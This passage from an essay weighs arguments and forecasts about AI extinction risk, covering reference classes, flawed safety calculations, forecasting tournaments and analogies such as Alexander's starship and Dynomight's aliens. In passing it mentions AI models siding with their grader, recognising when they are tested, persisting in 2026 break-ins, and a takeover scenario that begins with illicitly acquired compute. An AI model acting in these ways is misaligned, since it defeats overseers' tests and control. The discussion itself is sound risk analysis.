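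Critics often complain that such exercises end in "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that we can at least see which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. That seems right. Someone who starts at 50% is treating the arrival of humans as nearly the only relevant precedent, while someone who starts at one in a million needs to explain why AI is much safer than the asteroids and bioweapons in the second row, which average about 1 in 19,000.

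### Claims that sound ridiculous

Most people who dismiss the risk have never compared AI with great apes. They have heard many wild claims in their lives, nearly all of which were false, and this sounds like another. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, a forum post whose author takes the risk seriously, tries to state the reaction as a proper argument. It uses a sceptic called Bob, who has several reasons for doubt:

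- Humanity has grown richer for 12,000 years, through every plague and war.
- Clever theories often fail for reasons that nobody foresaw.
- People who spread alarm may gain attention or donations from it.
- The idea comes from science fiction, and a good story spreads whether or not it is true.

The last reason supports less than it seems to. Suppose one idea in ten is true and, independently, half of all ideas make good stories. Bob hears about an idea only if it is true or makes a good story. Out of 100 ideas, he hears of 50 that make good stories, five of them true, and five true ideas that don't. Every dull idea he hears is true, compared with only 10% of the good stories, but 10% is also the rate among ideas in general. So an idea's origin in science fiction is a reason to discount its fame, but not to think it less likely to be true than an idea picked at random.

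Bob's first reason started an argument in the comments over which reference class to use. One reader pointed out that nearly every species has gone extinct, including every other species of human. The author replied that those classes suggest an end in thousands or millions of years, not one soon. Another reader noticed that the growth curve in the post, if extended, reaches infinity in 2047. Since that trend would break down within a few decades, it is weak support for expecting business as usual.

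A third reader thought that such reactions help people decide whether to look into a claim, but that the detailed arguments should mostly replace them once someone has looked. This is sensible, because whether a claim sounds ridiculous depends partly on the listener. Not long ago, many people found the idea of a machine that could hold a conversation ridiculous. Nobody has compiled a list of ridiculous-sounding claims, recorded before anyone knew the answers, so the base rate of true claims among them is unknown. It is probably low, which is a fair reason to demand good evidence. The post's author concludes that the case for AI risk is at least as strong as Bob's case against it.

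### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor would abandon the search for a reference class. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they accept that no forecast has a perfectly correct one and that AI differs from car accidents only in degree, but they think the difference is too large for a reference class to be useful. They argue that we can learn nothing from extinct animals or industrial accidents about whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or would lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

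Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification, and they don't think a forecaster's hunch is good enough, particularly for costly measures such as limits on releasing AI models openly.

No human track record is long enough to show that someone exaggerates very small risks, so a forecaster's good record can't replace reasons for their estimate of such a risk. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never goes below 1%, so G calls a one-in-a-million risk 1%. F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

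The thought experiment is convincing for disputes between 1% and one in a million. It is less relevant to higher estimates, because a forecaster who keeps giving 30% to things that hardly ever happen will be clearly miscalibrated after a few dozen forecasts. Even so, a good record on elections might not carry over to forecasts about AI.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to the demand for well-founded probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to cite either. Officials often have to work with rough, disputed estimates from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice with risks. A government that rejects every estimate of AI risk and leaves AI companies alone is acting as if the risk were small.

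The reply shows that governments can't avoid judging the risk, but it doesn't improve the available figures. How much their quality matters depends on the policy. If a safety test would be worth its cost at a risk of 0.1%, officials needn't settle whether the true figure is 0.4% or 3%. But a ban on open models might be worthwhile at 3% and not at 0.4%, and in that case Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is serious.

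### Why asteroids are different

An asteroid has never wiped out humanity, yet people with very different worldviews can agree on roughly how likely it is. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, tries to explain why the same doesn't happen with AI. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable way of interpreting the evidence leads to about the same figure. Astronomers who start out disagreeing about an asteroid can keep measuring its path until the data outweigh their initial opinions, because each measurement bears directly on whether it will hit the Earth.

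The essay argues that evidence about AI lacks this power. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if doom is coming ÷ how likely it is if not).

Suppose one person puts the odds of catastrophe at 9 to 1 and another at 1 to 99, and a year passes without a disaster. If both expected a quiet year whether or not a catastrophe was coming, the likelihood ratio is 1, and they disagree exactly as much as before. Some evidence may even increase their disagreement. When a new model discovers many security flaws, one person concludes that AI is getting out of control, and the other concludes that governments will now take notice and regulate it.

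The essay goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would not change people's initial opinions. Many pessimists expect a catastrophe fairly soon after AI surpasses people, so a few decades with such AI and no catastrophe would be strong evidence against their view. Experiments can also help distinguish between rival views before any disaster happens, as the tests of whether models side with their grader began to do.

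The essay's remedy is for opponents to agree in advance on a warning sign and on what it would mean. For example, they might agree that an AI takeover would have to begin with a system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing power. Each year without such a theft would then mildly reassure both sides, and a theft would alarm both. They have to agree beforehand because otherwise each side will explain the event in its own way.

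The essay also criticizes the definitions, since nobody can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential" by watching for any finite time. This is a good reason to ask forecasters about something more definite, such as whether everyone will be dead by 2100.

### Estimating from a mechanism

Astronomers can judge the risk from asteroids without relying on past extinctions because they understand how asteroids move. Physicists have also used a known mechanism to judge dangers that nobody had ever faced.

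In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Fusion would release energy, which might fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. No one had exploded such a bomb, so physicists had no past cases to count. Instead, Hans Bethe and others compared how fast burning nitrogen would produce energy with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. They calculated that it would lose energy faster, so the reaction would die out. The first atomic bomb test, Trinity, did not ignite the atmosphere in July 1945.

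The physicists could do this because they had a well-tested theory of radiation and some measurements of how nuclei behave. No comparable theory predicts which goals a trained AI system will have or how much power it could gain. An estimate built from Katja Grace's three premises also follows a mechanism, but people have to guess the probability of each step.

In 1954 designers at Los Alamos expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15. Their model had ignored the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the case to show that experts can get a calculation badly wrong even when they know that lives depend on it.

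### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose that a report on some experiment puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. The catastrophe can happen in two ways, either with the argument sound or with it flawed. These exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

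P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability of two things together is the probability of the second, times the probability of the first given the second. Hence

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Now suppose that the argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

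The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. The assumed flaw rate of one in 1,000 is modest. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

A smaller probability in the report would therefore hardly help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the machine would make a disastrous black hole. If we put 10⁻⁴⁰ into the formula in place of one in a billion, the answer is still about one in a million.

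A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. If each has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both fail only one time in a million. The physicists who assessed the LHC in 2008 built their case this way. They argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and we would already know from cosmic rays that such objects are harmless. If that was wrong too, cosmic rays would have created the same black holes inside very dense stars, and the stars would have been destroyed, yet astronomers still see old stars of this kind.

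Ord and colleagues thought this was commendable but not sufficient. An accident would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. To keep expected deaths below 1,000, the overall risk had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of an accident given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low.

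A safety study for an earlier collider, on Long Island, put the risk from one kind of exotic matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%. In 2005, after the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the argument left out the fact that people can only observe a planet that has survived. When they corrected this, the estimated risk was below one in a trillion per year. This is a precedent for assigning a fairly low probability to disaster even if a safety argument is flawed, since such a flaw doesn't usually mean that disaster is likely.

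Ord and colleagues consider a parody of the formula, in which nobody should ever drop a pencil because any argument that doing so is safe might be flawed. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The second reply is Hansson's test of alternative effects. It rules out the worry about pencils but not the worry about a collider, which creates conditions that are rare on Earth, so leaving it switched off does not seem as likely to cause a disaster as running it.

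Applied to AI, the formula pulls confident people on both sides towards the middle. Take a sceptic whose argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% risk if it is, the total is about 0.5%. The author of the post about ridiculous claims reasoned in a similar way from the other side. He or she thought that Yudkowsky's theory, if right, made catastrophe about 99% likely, but gave the theory only a 20% chance of being right and left a risk of about 50% if it was wrong:

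0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.50 ≈ 60%.

Someone who would put the risk at 5% without the theory gets 24% from the same formula. So the answer depends heavily on the risk a person would assign if the theory failed, which has to come from a reference class or a guess.

### How forecasters have done on AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, was the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk. Its 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting shorter-term events. They spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

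The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 shorter-term questions from the tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four tests of AI ability, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

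The same people expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, so a mechanical outside view did at least as well as expertise on the tournament's questions.

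*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18.

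Some people expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure that later data raised to about 75%. AI was moving more slowly than in one of the boldest scenarios, but much faster than most forecasters had expected.

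These are errors about the pace of progress, and it is tempting to conclude that the superforecasters were also wrong about catastrophe. The step from one to the other needs care. We can split their estimate in two:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(superhuman AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe | superhuman AI by 2100).

Suppose a superforecaster who gave 0.38% had put the first factor at 40% and now raises it to 95%. If nothing else changes, the estimated risk rises to 0.9%, more than double the old figure but still far below the experts' 3%. Faster progress makes it more likely that the "if" in Grace's premises will soon come true, but it doesn't settle what goals such systems will have.

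The second factor might rise as well, since a faster pace leaves less time for safety research. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of any long-term risk, so better forecasters didn't tend to worry more. This doesn't vindicate the low estimates either, because the resolved questions were about exam scores and hydrogen prices, and none were about whether an AI system would turn against its developers.

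## Parallels used against dismissals of the risk

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued roughly that forecasts about AI are so unreliable that people should stop making them, and concluded that people should press ahead with AI anyway. Scott Alexander answered him with a parody. People who take the risk seriously argue by parallel about as readily as sceptics do, and their parallels have to meet the same conditions.

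### The starship

Cowen argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come, and that nobody today can foresee what AI will do. He called for "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely and extinction is one distant possibility among many. He also thought that people who reason about the future from scratch grow more pessimistic the longer they talk, because destruction is easier to describe than how everything will hold together.

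In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander reduced this argument to two steps: the situation is completely uncertain, therefore it will be fine. By the same reasoning, if astronomers spotted an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth, there would be nothing to worry about, because nobody would have any idea what it would do.

Alexander tried several versions of Cowen's case because he had trouble finding a strong one. Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions never wipe out humanity, but one could reply that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors. Perhaps he meant that extinction is only one of many possibilities. In Alexander's parallel about aliens, they might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, or they might have died long ago. By this reasoning, a list of 100 possibilities would put the chance that they kill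 us at 1%, and adding more possibilities would lower it further.

That calculation also treats extinction as a single scenario, when many different scenarios could end in it. If there are 100 equally likely scenarios and everyone dies in 20 of them, each scenario has a probability of 1%, but the risk of extinction is 20%. So even if Cowen is right that every specific story about AI is unlikely, the danger could still be large.

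The parody refutes the inference from "nobody knows" to "it will probably be fine". We know as little about the starship as about advanced AI, and hardly anyone would dismiss the danger from the starship. Alexander also says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule is shakier, because "the aliens will kill us", "the aliens will trade with us" and "the aliens will ignore us" can't all have a probability of 50%. His estimate of 33% for extinction by AI doesn't depend on the rule, since he reached it by thinking about the arguments.

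### What Cowen could say in reply

Cowen expected somebody to ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answered that staying on the ground isn't an option. Americans have enjoyed decades of relative safety and slow technological change, and in his view that period is ending whatever they decide about AI. At its best, his argument compares two gambles:

1. Nobody can predict the long-run results of developing AI, or of holding back.
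2. Holding back won't preserve the present calm, because the world is changing anyway and China may build AI first.
3. Going ahead offers large benefits, including help with other existential risks.
4. So people should go ahead.

The starship parody has no counterpart to the second and third steps of Cowen's argument. If we add them, the ship is going to land somewhere, its crew may know how to cure cancer, and any country that lights up a runway can get it to land sooner and on its own soil. Whether to light the runway is then a hard question, and some sensible people would say yes, so the parody no longer ends in an absurdity.

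In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes about AI and national security, says Cowen complained that Alexander's reply ignored history and China. Aschenbrenner accepts that the United States has to stay ahead of China, and he uses a different parallel. If a country were building nuclear weapons and its engineers weren't confident that they could control them, the presence of a rival would be no reason to neglect the controls. He recommends a huge research effort on controlling AI and independent tests before companies release powerful models.

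This parallel answers Cowen's argument much better than the starship parallel does, because it assumes that the race will go on. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow, since Cowen also favours AI safety work and has funded some of it. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years, which is far below Alexander's figure but enough to justify a lot of safety research.

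Cowen's agnosticism also conflicts with the rest of his case. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of AI, nobody can foresee whether it will prolong American dominance, as he hopes it will. He might answer that new technologies have usually done more good than harm, but if he relies on that base rate, he is no longer radically agnostic.

More recently Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that an investor could use. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) replied that such people had given him mostly optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it had paid off well. Their success is evidence that they understood how fast AI would progress, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right to fear AI, and investors could not collect returns after human extinction.

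### Rutherford's moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, tells this story to people who are sure that machines will never surpass human intelligence.

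Alexander at first thought Russell's example was a helpful warning, but in his 2024 essay about coffee he changed his mind, or at least became uneasy. A hostile paraphrase of Russell would be that at least one thing was possible, so superintelligent AI is possible too. This has the same form as the argument from harmless coffee, and an opponent can just as easily cite perpetual motion machines, which scientists correctly said were impossible.

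A single case can refute a claim that allows no exceptions. Rutherford's mistake refutes the claim that a technology can't happen once a leading expert has ruled it out. Few people knew more about the nucleus than he did, so the claim can't be defended by saying that today's sceptics are better informed. But his mistake hardly weakens the milder claim that experts are usually right about such things. If they are right 95% of the time, we should still expect a few mistakes like his.

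Russell needs his example to show only that a confident dismissal may be wrong, while the people who use the coffee example need it to show that AI will be safe. But few sceptics claim to be completely certain, so his example can make them only slightly more humble.

The story also makes the warning time look shorter than it was. Szilard had an idea in 1933 but knew of no element that would make it work. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

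Failed dismissals of AI itself are more relevant. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander recalls that the language models of 2022 couldn't count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then one more. He predicted then that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker, a psychologist, guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 solved the problem easily, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alexander chose his opponent, so this isn't a random sample of sceptics, but Benjamin Todd's much wider comparison of forecasts supports the same conclusion.

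### Aliens with an IQ of 300

When Hodan Omaar compared AI with an alien invasion, much of the absurdity came from the fact that nobody expects one. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight supposes instead that the aliens are on their way. The argument in *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments* (2025) runs roughly like this:

1. If aliens with an IQ of 300 were about to arrive on Earth, that would be worrying.
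2. AI systems with that level of intelligence may well arrive in the next few decades.
3. Nobody knows what such systems would be like, so they might as well be aliens.
4. So their arrival is worrying too.

The comparison with aliens is aimed at sceptics who won't worry about AI until someone explains exactly how it would hurt people. Few of them would wait for such an explanation before worrying about the aliens.

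In an online discussion of the post, one reader objected that current AI is "a fancy guessing algorithm" and nothing like an alien with an IQ of 300. Another replied that nobody was talking about current systems. The reply is correct, since the second premise is about future systems, but the argument therefore depends on a forecast.

An IQ of 300 makes little sense as a literal score, so it can only mean "much cleverer than anyone". IQ scores compare people with one another, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 300 is more than 13 standard deviations above average. On a normal curve, about one person in 10⁴⁰ would score that high, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

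Pinker would object even to that. As Alexander quotes him, he denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason for progress to stop just short of human ability. He adds that models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

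The reply doesn't address Pinker's point about experiments. But that point doesn't distinguish the two cases, because aliens would also have to do experiments and would still worry us.

A more promising difference is that AI systems may not have wants, whereas aliens who have crossed interstellar space presumably do. Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls that his main argument in early 2025 was that an AI would need wants in order to want to kill us, and that it might have none. The parallel therefore assumes, without giving a reason, Katja Grace's first premise that AI is likely to be goal-directed. Gowers, a mathematician, now places his old objection among the arguments that occur to everyone at first and already have standard answers. The persistence of the models in the 2026 break-ins partly answers it.

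Sceptics can also point out that people build AI, whereas aliens would just arrive. Engineers can train AI on human writing, test it and decline to release it. People who worry about AI can't dismiss this difference, because they usually cite it themselves in reply to Omaar. If they argue that AI is more likely to arrive than aliens because people are building it, they also have to accept that building it gives people more influence over what arrives.

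To take account of this, suppose that companies are raising the aliens from embryos on a diet of human books, and competing to put them to work. The companies test each alien first, but some of the aliens can tell when they are being tested. Many people would worry less than before, and would ask to see the test results. The parallel therefore leads back to the evidence about real AI systems and can't replace it.

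One reader suggested making the parallel more alarming by adding that AI can copy itself. Dynomight preferred to leave this out, because every extra assumption gives people something else to dispute, and the aim was to find the scenario that is hardest to deny. With so few assumptions, the argument supports only a weak conclusion. Dynomight thinks the risk is quite large and worth spending a significant amount of money on, but concedes that the argument doesn't imply this, and that anyone who recommends a policy has to weigh its risks against its benefits.

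### A time like any other

The American writer Freddie deBoer wants people to distrust the idea that they live at a turning point. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, he compares it with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. He assumes that humanity will last 300,000 years, most of them already past. A person who lives to 100 sees about 0.03% of that (deBoer mistakenly wrote 0.33%). He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period fell within that person's life, and that people are inclined to believe it anyway because they feel important.

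In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he added a second parallel, to movements that expected the world to be transformed. His examples include the Xhosa who slaughtered their cattle after a girl prophesied that this would drive out the British, and the enthusiasts who thought the Human Genome Project would end ordinary medicine. He thinks the best bet is always that tomorrow will be more or less like today.

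Alexander's reply, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, relies on a parallel with nuclear war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of American missiles and correctly judged it false. Alexander thinks this was probably the closest humanity has come to destroying itself in 300,000 years. It happened in deBoer's lifetime, which should have been almost impossible by deBoer's reasoning.

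The reasoning fails because it assumes that important events are spread evenly over the calendar. Alexander distinguishes three ways in which they might be spread:

| Events spread evenly over | Example | Share that falls in one modern lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Asteroid strikes | 0.03% |
| People | The birth of the greatest playwright | About 7% |
| Technical and economic progress | The greatest invention so far | About 15% |

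The 7% is the share of all humans ever born who are alive now. The 15% is Alexander's rough guess, which allows for deBoer's point that growth has slowed since about 1970. Nuclear weapons and AI belong in the bottom row, since nobody could have built either in the Stone Age. Two changes on the largest scale have happened so far, the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution, so Alexander puts the chance of another in our lifetime at about 30%. He has only two cases to go on, and he has to assume that such changes will keep coming at the same rate.

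His figure for an apocalypse is weaker, as he admits. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of everyone who ever lived would have been alive to see it, so being one of them would be no great coincidence. But 7% is not the chance that the world will end.

DeBoer allows that a time can be special, but he calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. How strong that evidence must be depends on the starting probability. To reach even odds, someone who starts at 0.03% needs evidence about 3,000 times as likely in a special time as in an ordinary one. Someone who starts at 7% needs evidence about 13 times as likely, and someone who starts at 30% needs evidence a little over twice as likely.

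With strong enough evidence, the prior probability hardly matters. Alexander gives the example of a baby who has a 0.05% chance of being born in Los Angeles, but who should disregard that figure on seeing the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward. One of deBoer's readers compared him to an airline passenger who recites the low rate of crashes after a wing has come off. These parallels refute anyone who refuses to consider current evidence, but deBoer does consider it. In 2025 he pointed to chatbots that invented facts and lost at chess to a 1970s games console. Those failures were a fair reason to doubt the systems of the time, but they are a poor guide to models that solve famous problems in mathematics.

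### The same parallel, opposite conclusions

In the discussion with Dynomight, one reader accepted the comparison with the aliens but wasn't much alarmed. He thought the aliens would probably be fine for about two hundred years, would help with more urgent dangers, and would become riskier as their numbers approached 100,000. By then, he thought, people would probably have modified themselves and the aliens to be about equally capable.

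Someone who accepts that two cases stand or fall together still has to decide which way they fall. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that the aliens would be dangerous and, considering AI separately, thinks there is a 30% chance that it would be. Ben's figures are 60% for the aliens and 5% for AI. Both then become convinced that either the aliens and AI are both dangerous or neither is. If their two opinions were independent until then, Ann's probability that both are dangerous is

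(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79%,

and Ben's is

(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 7%.

The parallel has made Ann far more worried about AI, but it has mainly made Ben stop worrying about the aliens. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Ann was surer of her opinion about the aliens and Ben of his about AI, so each changed the less firm opinion to match the firmer one.

Heidelberger's heroin parody didn't have this problem, because everyone already knew that drinking water doesn't lead to addiction. Nobody has met aliens with an IQ of 300, so Ann can't show Ben that he is wrong about them.
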